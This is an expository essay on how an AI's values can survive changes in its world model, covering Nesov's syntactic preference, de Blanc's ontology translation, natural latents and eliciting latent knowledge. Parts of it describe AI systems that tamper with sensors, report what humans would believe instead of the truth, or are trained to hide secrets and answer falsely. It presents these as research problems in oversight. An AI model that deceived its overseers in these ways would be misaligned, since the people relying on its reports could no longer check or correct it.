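The thermostat's preference is now an ordering of four pairs of outcomes. From best to worst, they are a comfortable room with a particle speed of 6, a comfortable room with a speed of 9, a chilly room with a speed of 6, and a chilly room with a speed of 9. The room's comfort takes priority over the speed. The thermostat now has a preference about particle speeds, although nobody defined comfort in terms of particles.

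The ordering preserves which mistake is more serious, but not how much more serious it is. Under the designer's original utilities, the wrong response to "cold" reduces utility by 5/12 and the wrong response to "warm" reduces it by 1/12, so the first mistake is five times as serious.

The example also shows why Nesov wanted every possible world program. In the room program alone, "Regulate" and "Always on" both produce a comfortable room, because they differ only in their response to the reading "warm", which the program never sends. The syntactic preference ranks "Regulate" higher, but no ordering of the room's outcomes can match that ranking when both strategies lead to the same outcome. If two strategies differ at all, they give different outputs after some sequence of inputs. One of the possible world programs supplies that sequence and ends with an outcome that records the agent's response.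 Across all possible world programs, every strategy therefore has its own collection of outcomes, and the ranking of strategies carries over to these collections unchanged.

However, no strategy can produce certain combinations of outcomes. Suppose a third program simulates a greenhouse, also sends the reading "cold", and has the seedlings die if the heater comes on. The thermostat cannot produce both a comfortable room and living seedlings, because it has to give the same response to the same reading. The syntactic preference doesn't rank that combination, whereas a utility function over outcomes could.

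The preference about outcomes also depends on how a world program is connected to the agent. If the particle program sent "cold" instead of "warm" at the start, the same ranking of strategies would favour a speed of 9 over a speed of 6. A thermostat that responds to one reading cannot detect the change, but an agent that responds to long histories can compare its readings with the effects of its actions. Its syntactic preference can rank strategies that check the sensor above those that rely on it without checking. The proposal is therefore more plausible for a person than the toy example suggests, though the ranking would have to be vastly larger.

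Nesov described the procedure as factoring out the real world, which leaves the "syntactic backbone of preference", and then reintroducing a controllable version of the world in any convenient mathematical form. He said that this sidesteps the question of whether the model is "actually the real world". It also makes Putnam's permutation argument less threatening. A machine that acts on its reading of a theory will give the medal to Gatlin if that reading is wrong, whereas a machine with a syntactic preference acts on its ranking of strategies. Someone who interprets the ranking with different world programs will describe the machine's preference differently, but the machine will do the same thing.

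### Preferences that depend on the nature of reality

Wei Dai thought the approach was worth exploring but saw at least two major problems. The first was how to separate a person's true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and faulty hardware. Nesov replied that an agent with human preferences would itself worry about the state of its hardware. The second was that the approach left out the real world, while Wei Dai's own preferences seemed to him to depend logically on the ultimate nature of reality. He was then inclined to think that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he said he wouldn't know what he preferred until he worked out exactly what that meant. He asked what would happen if somebody extracted his preferences before then.

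Nesov began his answer with the principle that designers of Friendly AI should "be lazy". Wherever possible, they should leave problems that people want solved to the machine, rather than solve them in order to build it. The nature of reality is one such problem. A machine with Wei Dai's syntactic preference would pursue the question in the same sense that Wei Dai would, and its designers would not need to know the answer or even understand the question.

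This is possible because a process can define something before anyone carries it out. For example, nobody knows the first prime number larger than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but it is completely defined, because testing each larger number in turn would eventually find it. Nesov thought Wei Dai could be in a similar position. Dai may not know his preference, but he may know how he would want to discover it, and that process defines the preference. His remaining uncertainty would be logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a complete definition implies.

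The reply resolves the worry about timing, because if the definition is a process, extracting it before Wei Dai has finished does no harm. The analogy with primes is weaker. Everyone who searches for the prime correctly will find the same number, but a philosopher might reach different conclusions about reality depending on which arguments he heard first. "What Wei Dai would conclude" could then describe several preferences, and the designers would have to specify the inquiry more precisely before handing it over.

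Wei Dai worried instead that the reply might lead to an endless regress. A machine that pursued his questions as he would might build exact simulations of people inside itself, who would then build another Friendly AI to work out their preferences, and so on. Nesov answered that the machine would look for strategies that rank highly in the person's preference, and would be better at finding them than she is, rather than copy what she does.

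He added that even a machine with no such advantage would have to keep its preference from drifting. He had argued on his blog that humanity can reshape the world but lacks "reflective consistency", the ability to preserve its preference while doing so. Human values may drift, and people may be unable to stop an agent with different values from taking over. A machine with a fixed preference could work on the same problem forever and protect that preference from competitors.

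Nesov's opponent in the earlier thread did not accept that drift was a defect. He said that people often change their preferences in response to experience and argument, and deliberately seek out experiences and arguments that will change them. He did not want to be reflectively consistent in Nesov's sense. Nesov replied that preference, as he used the word, already includes a person's judgments about which changes in themselves would be good. A machine that preserved those judgments could still change its mind whenever they favoured doing so. This position is consistent, but it greatly expands the preference that the designers have to copy.

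### What Nesov claimed and later revised

In the March discussion, Nesov believed he had a satisfactory solution to the ontology problem for the purposes of Friendly AI. In April he said that syntactic preference solved the problem, helped focus the search for a mathematical structure to represent preference, and gave a more technical formulation of the task of extracting preference from a person. He called the ontology problem "a complete show-stopper" for semantic preference. When Wei Dai objected that there were other ways around it, Nesov explained that he meant only that somebody had to solve it somehow. He said syntactic preference was one way and Wei Dai's alternatives could conceivably work too.

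The claim to have solved the problem is strongest when a utility function loses its domain or is applied to a state that nobody listed. New physics doesn't change a program's possible inputs and outputs, and a ranking of complete strategies covers every sequence of inputs, including evidence for theories nobody has thought of yet. A designer also doesn't need to find the part of the machine's model that represents diamonds. But the ranking must now contain the information that a definition of diamond would have supplied, and it is far too large to write by hand.

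Nesov had never described a way to extract a preference from a human being, and he called his ideas on the subject too vague to share usefully. He expected that no general method could determine whether two agents have the same preference, just as none can determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same outputs. He thought people could still verify it in special cases, such as two copies of one program. He was not confident that the research would lead anywhere, but said it was the best approach he knew. Wei Dai had even fewer ideas about how to extract a syntactic preference from an arbitrary program than about how to pursue the alternatives.

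Nesov changed the form of the idea in a later post, *Notion of preference in ambient control*, which described an agent that reasons in a formal logical theory with one symbol for its action and another for utility. The agent's program supplies the axioms that define the action, and the agent's preference consists of the axioms that define utility. The agent looks for provable statements such as "if the action is 1, the utility is 1,000" and performs the action for which it has proved the highest utility. The approach remained partly syntactic because, as Nesov said in the comments, the agent recognises its possible actions as strings of text without perceiving what they mean.

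Nesov also came to doubt that preference was the right thing to extract. Some months after May 2010, he wrote that he had long had the intuition that a single thing called preference summarises all that people care about. He now saw preference as one part of a larger decision problem, which also includes initial probabilities, and he thought that an agent can judge every part of that problem, including its own preference. He concluded that no human being can know exactly what she cares about and that exact extraction is impossible. In his view, a Friendly AI would be a fallible heuristic, still subject to moral judgment. Another commenter remarked that people were already in essentially this situation. Nesov said he was glad to have arrived at a normal conclusion after writing so much on the subject.

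## Keeping the reference to the world and translating it when the world model changes

Nesov's proposal defines preferences without reference to the world, which is used only as an interpretation. The more conventional approach is to define values in terms of things in the world and, whenever we adopt a better model, work out what those things correspond to in it.

This fits how people describe their own wishes. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a woman who hopes that a man she knew, who went missing ten years ago, is living a happy life. She may never find out whether he is, but her hope is still about him, so a description of her preference that never mentions him seems to omit what she cares about.

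People also seem to keep their values while their models change. An infant's model may change more than any physicist's. On one account in developmental psychology, infants have to learn that a spoon still exists when they can't see it. A reader of Wei Dai's post about the coin-collecting robot argued that it is hard to believe babies' wants are rewritten in the weeks when they learn this. If people can carry values from one ontology to another, they must have some procedure for it, and a designer might be able to write one down.

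### De Blanc's method

De Blanc tried to define such a translation for finite state models. A programmer specifies an ontology she understands and assigns a utility to each of its states. A program then translates those utilities into every other ontology the agent might adopt, ideally before anyone switches the agent on, so that the agent never lacks a utility function. De Blanc worked out the translation between an old ontology, O₀, and a new one, O₁, where the agent has the same possible actions and sensor readings in both.

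In the simplest case, a function φ maps each new state to the old state it most resembles, and the old utility function *U* gives that state's utility. The new utility function is therefore *U*∘φ (apply φ, then *U*). Since a new state may resemble several old ones, φ returns a probability for each old state. If it matches a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7 times the first state's utility plus 0.3 times the second's. Written as a matrix, φ has a column for each new state and a row for each old one.

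De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match them up perfectly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. He expected good models to be similar because they model the same reality.

To measure similarity, he added a function from old states to new ones, which he called φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly reverse φ. The two functions let each model simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. To simulate the new model, φ maps a new state to its old counterpart, the old model predicts the effect of an action *x*, and φ⁻¹ maps that prediction back to new states. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. If *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ are the two models' transition matrices for action *x*, then φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to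 *T*₁ˣ, and φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar sensor readings. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are their sensor matrices, *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, the divergence *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. It is zero when the distributions match, and infinite when *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

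Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc's printed formula has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but the dimensions of those matrices don't match. *A*₀ outputs sensor readings, while φ⁻¹ takes states as input. The version above follows his description in words.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays put. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so cell 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

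His program used hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, and different runs did reach different solutions. The table below shows the best φ from ten runs. The bottom two rows show the utility of each new cell, first for de Blanc's goal and then for the goal of standing in old cell 3.

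| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still walk to the right end, as almost anyone would expect. But the sensor makes this case easy, because only one cell in each model produces the reading "right end". If φ matched new cell 5 entirely to any old cell other than the right-end one, *A*₀φ would rule out a reading that *A*₁ makes certain, and the penalty would be infinite.

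The fit is much worse in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 2 to new cell 3. The simulation first matches new cell 2 to old cell 2, and the old model predicts a move to old cell 3. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ then maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. This error adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the total.

De Blanc says that the agent can nearly recover its initial information after translating from one ontology to the other and back. This holds for the two end cells, but the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to map to either of its neighbours.

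Under the alternative goal, the agent would head for new cell 4 and treat the middle cell as about half as good. It would choose a guaranteed place in the middle cell over a gamble with a 40% chance of new cell 4 and a 60% chance of the left end, because the middle cell's value of 0.496 is higher than the gamble's expected value of 0.4.

Nothing in the old goal implied any of this. The designer might have wanted the agent two steps from the left end, which is now new cell 3, or one step from the right end, which is now new cell 4. In the corridor she believed in, both descriptions referred to the same cell, so she had no reason to choose between them. The chemist who had never heard of neutrons was in the same position with carbon. In the translation, the choice is determined by a measure of structural similarity that the designer never endorsed as a statement of what she wanted.

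A cautious machine could treat a number like 0.496 as a warning and ask her what she meant. It would then ask about new cell 3 but not new cell 4, which φ matches to old cell 3 with certainty. If she meant two steps from the left, that match is wrong. De Blanc's original goal also has a second reading. He allowed that, at a stretch, the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected, but his method gives that cell no utility.

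De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it covers only one class of ontologies and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. The restriction to fixed sensors is serious because new theories often come with new instruments. For example, the method does not apply to an agent that acquires a mass spectrometer along with the concept of a neutron.

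### Whether people translate at all

De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values in new ontologies. Wei Dai doubted that they do, because he thought they leave their values attached to their everyday model of the world. If he is right, people who still enjoy apples after adopting a new ontology have not translated their values, and a designer would have no human translation procedure to copy.

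The LessWrong wiki had offered the loss of religious faith as an example of a change in world model that people survive. Wei Dai thought it too mild to count, because it only sets the number of gods to zero in a model that still contains oneself, other people and inert matter, whereas a model made of particles contains none of these things. One reader disagreed and thought it was harder to discover that something does not exist. Another suggested that believers could replace "do what God wants" with "do what God would want if God existed". This keeps the old value defined, but a believer could equally decide that the value no longer applies.

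Wei Dai still hoped that a general algorithm for moving between ontologies might settle many ethical questions at once. One of his readers thought that the problem had too many solutions. Many translations would keep the robot collecting change in its usual surroundings, and they can differ everywhere else. The goal of old cell 3 is a small example of this.

### Composing the world, the map and the judgment

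One reply to Wei Dai held that a person's values were about the physical world from the start. If so, nobody needs to translate them. Let *m* be the process from the world to her mental map, and *j* the process from the map to her judgment. The composition *j*∘*m* has the same form as *U*∘φ, but the actual workings of her eyes and brain replace de Blanc's φ. On this view, new physics lets her describe *j*∘*m* in more detail but never leaves it undefined.

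As with the robot's washers and coins, the composition preserves her errors along with her values, and a machine could exploit those errors. If the missing man were dead and a forger sent his friend the letters he would have written, her map would be the same as if he were alive. A machine that maximised *j*∘*m* would rank finding him and hiring the forger equally.

The composition also has gaps. Wei Dai objected that *m* would have to take any possible state of the world as input, and he could not see what process would do that. The reply was that as physics advances, people get better at describing how their brains depend on the world. That helps only in worlds where the person has a brain to describe. Someone can care what happens after her death, but a world without her contains no mental map for *j* to evaluate.

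The person who made the reply expected further work after the redescription. Once someone sees in detail how her judgments depend on the world, she will dislike some of what she sees and want to correct it, and her preference includes those corrections. She would certainly reject a judgment that rewards forged letters. But then the definition depends mostly on her corrections, and so on what she would endorse if she knew more. This makes it close to Nesov's account of preference, and it provides no independent way to keep values referring to the world.

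### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth isolates the difficulty by imagining a person who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most quantities in her model are latent variables, which she infers and never directly observes. For example, she sees only patterns of light, and from them she infers trees and other people's happiness. Her utility function takes these latent variables as inputs, and she cares about their true values rather than her estimates of them.

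It is hard to say what "true values" means, because a latent variable belongs to her model and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. If she values the happiness of ghosts, she wants the ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are. But there are no ghosts, so a machine designed to help her has nothing to improve. The machine may predict the world badly if it adopts her model, but a better model may lack the inputs to her utility function. The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to her latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

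Wentworth gives an example of how easily a machine can go wrong without an answer. Suppose the machine shows a person pictures of possible worlds for her to rank. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but she notices mass graves in only a few, usually in a photograph of a news broadcast. She ranks those few low. The machine infers that she objects to mass graves in the news, so it gives a higher rank to worlds where the killing goes unreported.

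Asking her to rank the machine's actions avoids the pictures, but she would have to foresee the consequences. Some actions may not fit her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's model. If we watch what she does instead, we can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people those choices never affect.

Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree would help it predict others. Wentworth took this as a reason to look for a general account of how latent variables correspond to the world.

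A commenter who had written about the same problem earlier thought this was the wrong goal. He argued that how to handle a concept that turns out to refer to nothing depends on the person's own preferences, so nobody should impose an answer. People constantly form and revise ontologies, and he thought a machine should learn how they would endorse doing so. It should also learn which beliefs they would endorse, because a machine that believes the moon is made of blue cheese will make untrustworthy plans even if its utility function is exactly right. This is a good objection to any purely structural matching, including de Blanc's. But it requires the machine to learn something harder, and the machine still has to connect what it learns to the person's words.

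### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a given concept. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The theorem concerns two properties that a latent variable may have:

- Mediation: once the value of the latent variable is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
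- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out the value of the latent variable, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A latent variable with both properties is called a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Under this assumption, Alice can be certain that the value of Bob's variable determines the value of hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

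For example, two rooms might share a boiler. Each room has a radiator, which is hot when the boiler is on and cold when it is off, and a lamp that the occupant switches on and off independently. *X*₁ is the state of the radiator and lamp in one room, and *X*₂ is their state in the other. Alice's latent variable is whether the boiler is on. She can infer this from either radiator, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one room by looking into the other.

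Bob has never heard of boilers and explains the rooms by the moods of a house spirit. Suppose one of these moods did not determine whether the radiators were hot. The radiators would still always match, so given that mood, looking at one would reveal the state of the other, which would violate mediation. So every mood must determine whether the radiators are hot, and hence whether the boiler is on. Alice can therefore find her concept in Bob's model even though he has no word for it.

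Suppose Alice also cares whether a person or a timer switched the boiler on. Neither room shows this, so Bob's model can leave it out. To prove that redundancy is necessary, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ or the whole of *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Anything that Alice cannot read off each part of the world separately will be missing from at least one of these models.

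The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The median of each batch is the side that came up more often. The second batch predicts the first batch's median with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines this median to within about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for a question whose two answers are equally likely.

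Their standard physical example is the temperature of a gas. When a gas is in equilibrium, its temperature can be estimated from any of several well-separated portions, and given that temperature, the detailed states of the portions are approximately independent. De Blanc's introductory example was an agent that wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature and then gave up classical physics. If the new theory makes the same predictions about two portions of gas, and its latent variables explain how the portions are related, then temperature is approximately a function of those variables. The agent can then keep its goal, and its designers could have known this in advance without knowing any quantum theory.

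This is the best evidence that translation can work in principle, but it covers only some cases. A natural latent doesn't always exist. The theorem also requires agreement about the observables, but the four-cell and five-cell corridors differ in the number of steps from one end to the other. Some things that people value may also fail redundancy. A stoic's pain might show in his voice but never in his face, in which case those two observables would not guarantee that another model contains the pain.

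Even when two agents make nearly the same predictions, their natural latents can differ greatly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. The other is almost certain that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated noise, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of roughly 2⁻⁵⁰, so their predictive distributions diverge by only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

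A commenter on that post questioned whether this was a defect, since one short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a system. Even if this behavior is correct, the guarantee can fail when a discovery overturns a model, which is when a designer most needs it. The post offers a partial fix by constructing latents that stay close when the distributions are close. The error bound grows with the number of variables, and the post calls the bound mediocre.

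*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claims that wherever there is a natural latent that involves some randomness, there is also one that the observables fix exactly. The first proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data, because they show up as three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The result gives researchers who find such a triple a reason to compute the exact constraint that the three variables share.

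### Eliciting latent knowledge

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a concept is present in another model, but in practice someone also has to extract it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A predictor learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. A complicated sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to forecast the picture correctly.

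They propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People supply the right answers in simple situations they fully understand. Two very different reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would answer all of these questions correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description fits. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

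The direct translator serves the same function as de Blanc's φ, and the human simulator reproduces *m*, the map with its errors included. They agree on easy questions. They disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. If the people supplying the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

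Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case in which the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar probabilistic model that must be matched to the human one. They looked for ways to penalise the human simulator and then tried to break each of them. Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only definitions of the concepts in question, while the human simulator has to contain an entire human model. But the penalty could fail if the predictor works with atoms or fields, because the definition of "a person in the room" could then be longer than the human model.

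Another idea was to penalise reporters that wait until the predictor has computed the final video, since the facts about the diamond should be available sooner. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter penalised for waiting therefore does better by reporting what people will believe than by reporting whether the diamond is safe.

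They thought a deep mismatch in physics was useful as an illustration but unlikely to happen, and they worried more about messy internal processes that match no human abstraction. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind of translation precisely. It treats an ontology as a function that turns a course of events into a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear ontology translation recovers one list exactly from another by taking weighted sums. For example, if a machine records how much diamond there is at each point in a vault, adding up those amounts gives the human feature "diamond in the vault". It is much less clear whether any weighted sum would give the feature "person".

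Some researchers doubt that a fully automatic method is possible, because it would be implausibly powerful. If a method could learn from finitely many easy cases, always extend correctly to at least one new case, and never approve a plan it should reject, it could be run repeatedly, with each new answer added to the training cases. It would eventually answer every question, including those that depend on human values the easy cases never mentioned. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* objected more directly that no method can be right in two settings where the easy cases have the same labels but some further case has different right answers. A safe method therefore has to answer "no" to that further case in both settings.

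An example from the same debate shows how translation can depend on values. A surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its mirrored body cannot use ordinary food. A mirrored diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Anyone deciding whether "healthy" and "in the vault" still apply after mirroring needs to know what people want from dogs and diamonds.

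One response is to have the reporter answer "ambiguous" whenever it is unsure, and have the planner use only plans that get a clear yes. This works if people don't mind losing some good plans, but the reporter has to detect the ambiguous cases. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would have had no reason to call the mirrored dog ambiguous.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun experimenting on an easier version of the problem, in which they know what the model is hiding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets, one of them about the user's gender. Its techniques, which use either the model's outputs alone or its internal workings, made an auditor more successful at uncovering the secrets.

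*MechELK* (2026) sets out tests for three open models. One test puts 1,200 factual questions to models that have learned to answer them wrongly while retaining the right answers. The main score is the share of recovered answers that are correct. Both designs need an answer key, so they test whether a machine will reveal something people can already express, not whether it will reveal a concept that humans lack.

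*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to go beyond the answer key by teaching the model how its answers should vary with the quality of the person or system judging them. In use, the model is instructed to answer as if the judge were ideal. The objection about easy cases applies here too, since two accounts of an ideal judge could agree about every judge used in training.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ontological crisis by looking for signs that a set of human concepts is missing one. A chemist who classifies samples by how they bond and by how much they weigh will find that the two classifications don't match until she adds the number of neutrons. The paper defines "frustration" as a contradiction among known concepts that is caused by an unobserved one. In experiments on artificial data and on real language and vision tasks,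 Parisini and colleagues detected frustration in the internal representations of large models. Adding the missing concept to a simpler, interpretable model brought human and machine representations closer together. A designer could use such a test to learn that her concept of carbon would have to be split, but she would still have to decide what a carbon-14 diamond was worth.

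## Stating values over mathematical structures, perceptions or beliefs

De Blanc's utility function covers only the states of one model, so he has to translate it into every ontology the agent might adopt. Other writers have looked for a domain that would remain valid whatever physicists discovered. The candidates are mathematical structures, the agent's own sensory input, and the propositions the agent can believe or doubt.

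### Preferences about how programs run

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and sensory input. It has to choose an output, Y. Any program that runs S as a subroutine with the input X will then receive Y, and what the program does next may depend on Y. An agent that cares how certain programs run can therefore influence them through its choice of output.

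Dai treated the physical universe as one such program or, more generally, as a mathematical object that contains S. Since the agent may not know which program its universe is, its preferences have to cover all the candidates. Call them P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and let E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on be possible execution histories, which are complete records of what each program does when it runs. The utility function *U* scores whole lists of histories. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these lists, and it returns the output with the highest value of

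Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) · *U*(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩).

This became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated it more formally. Given the sequence of programs, a designer has to specify the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the possible execution histories of each program, and the utility function, none of which refers to physical objects such as atoms or rooms.

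The name comes from how the theory handles evidence, which Dai illustrated with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100, and a powerful being tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, the being pays the AI $10,000, but only if the being predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. Suppose the predictions are perfect, utility equals dollars, and the two runs of the program count equally.

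| What the AI does if asked | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An AI that has just seen the coin land heads still pays, because its utility function still includes the run where the coin lands tails, and its answer affects that run through the being's prediction.

Discovering new physics would work in much the same way. An agent that discovers quantum mechanics learns which of the programs it cares about respond to its present output, but its preferences already covered the quantum programs. Dai later argued that people might therefore need to solve the ontology problem only once. After they had translated their preferences into preferences over all mathematical structures, any correct theory of quantum gravity would correspond to a structure they had already scored. Nesov objected that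 nobody will ever know the true laws of the universe with certainty. Dai replied that if reality consists of all possible programs running, its laws are not in doubt, and the agent is uncertain only about which programs contain it.

That single translation is a very large task, though, and Dai listed it as a major open problem. To score an execution history for diamonds, the utility function has to identify the diamonds in the record, and it must do this for every program, even one as strange as Arbital's simulated civilisation. De Blanc had trouble with a much simpler case, a single pair of corridors. Dai also acknowledged that his format was too general to be useful for some purposes. It can represent almost any preference, but it doesn't show how to merge two people's preferences.

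### From programs to all of mathematics

Dai's most ambitious version drew on the physicist Max Tegmark. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, Tegmark holds that the physical world *is* a mathematical structure. This goes further than saying that the world has the same form as one, which many scientists would agree with. In what Tegmark calls the Level IV multiverse, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically.

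Dai proposed that a general decision theory should take this multiverse as its default setting, though he did not claim that it exists. He argued that nobody can rule it out, and that people might care about some mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The agent's preference could be an ordering of combined statements in a formal set theory. The agent would then try to "optimize" mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

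Some mathematical facts depend on what an agent decides, though no decision could make 7 an even number. The output of a computer program is a mathematical fact, and if the program contains a copy of the agent, the output may depend on the agent's choice. Nesov built his later account of preference on this kind of dependence.

### A fixed definition that the agent can influence

In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov used Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. In simplified code, with 1 for taking the closed box and 2 for taking both, the problem looks like this:

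```
world():
    closed = 0 if predictor() is 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    if agent() is 2: return closed + 1,000
    otherwise:       return closed
```

The program *world* takes no inputs, so its code completely determines its output. The predictor is a different program from the agent, but it is known to give the same answer.

An agent that looks only at the place in the code where its own name appears will treat the contents of the closed box as settled. It will conclude that taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so it will take both and get $1,000. Nesov argued that the agent should work out where its influence lies from its own definition and the world's, rather than being told by the problem statement. Since the predictor's answer always equals the agent's, the agent can prove that the output is 1,000,000 if it returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2, so it returns 1. Nesov called this "ambient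 control", because the agent can affect the result from anywhere that its decision has logical consequences.

The method of searching for such proofs came from Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent will return 1, so every statement of the form "if the agent returns 2, the output is X" is true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. This holds whether X is 1,000 or a billion. But the agent cannot find a proof that returning 2 gives a billion. If it did, it would return 2, the premise would become true, and the axioms of arithmetic would have led to a false conclusion. As long as those axioms are consistent, the agent can compare its options as though each were possible.

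The same feature can cause mistakes in Dai's theory, which uses probabilities instead of proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent's faulty intuition gives a 99% probability to "if I return 1, the world returns 1" and to "if I return 2, the world returns 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements were true, the first only because the agent did not return 1, so nothing the agent later observes will show that its intuition was faulty.

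In Newcomb's problem, the number that *world* returns is the agent's utility. This gave Nesov his new notion of preference, a fixed program that computes utility. The program's definition matters rather than the number it returns. A program that always returns 1,000,000 has the same output as *world* does when the agent takes only the closed box, but it would give the agent nothing to decide.

One reader objected that many programs compute the same thing, and that an agent with limited time may prove more about one than another. He thought preference should be the function that the programs share. Nesov answered that a program without inputs computes only a single constant, so no such function exists. But he soon replaced the program with a set of axioms, which can define utility in any way that logic allows, even as a value that no computer could print. The reader agreed that this made the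 definition less arbitrary, but pointed out that there were still many logical systems to choose from.

On this account, an agent never has to revise its preference when it learns physics. Nesov said in the comments that such an agent can learn more about its preference only by working out further implications of the definition. Observations affect which of its prepared plans it carries out. This deals with the loss of a utility function's domain as thoroughly as Dai's theory does. Someone still has to supply the axioms, which looks easy in Newcomb's problem because the only values there are dollar amounts in two boxes.

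### Which structures count, and how much

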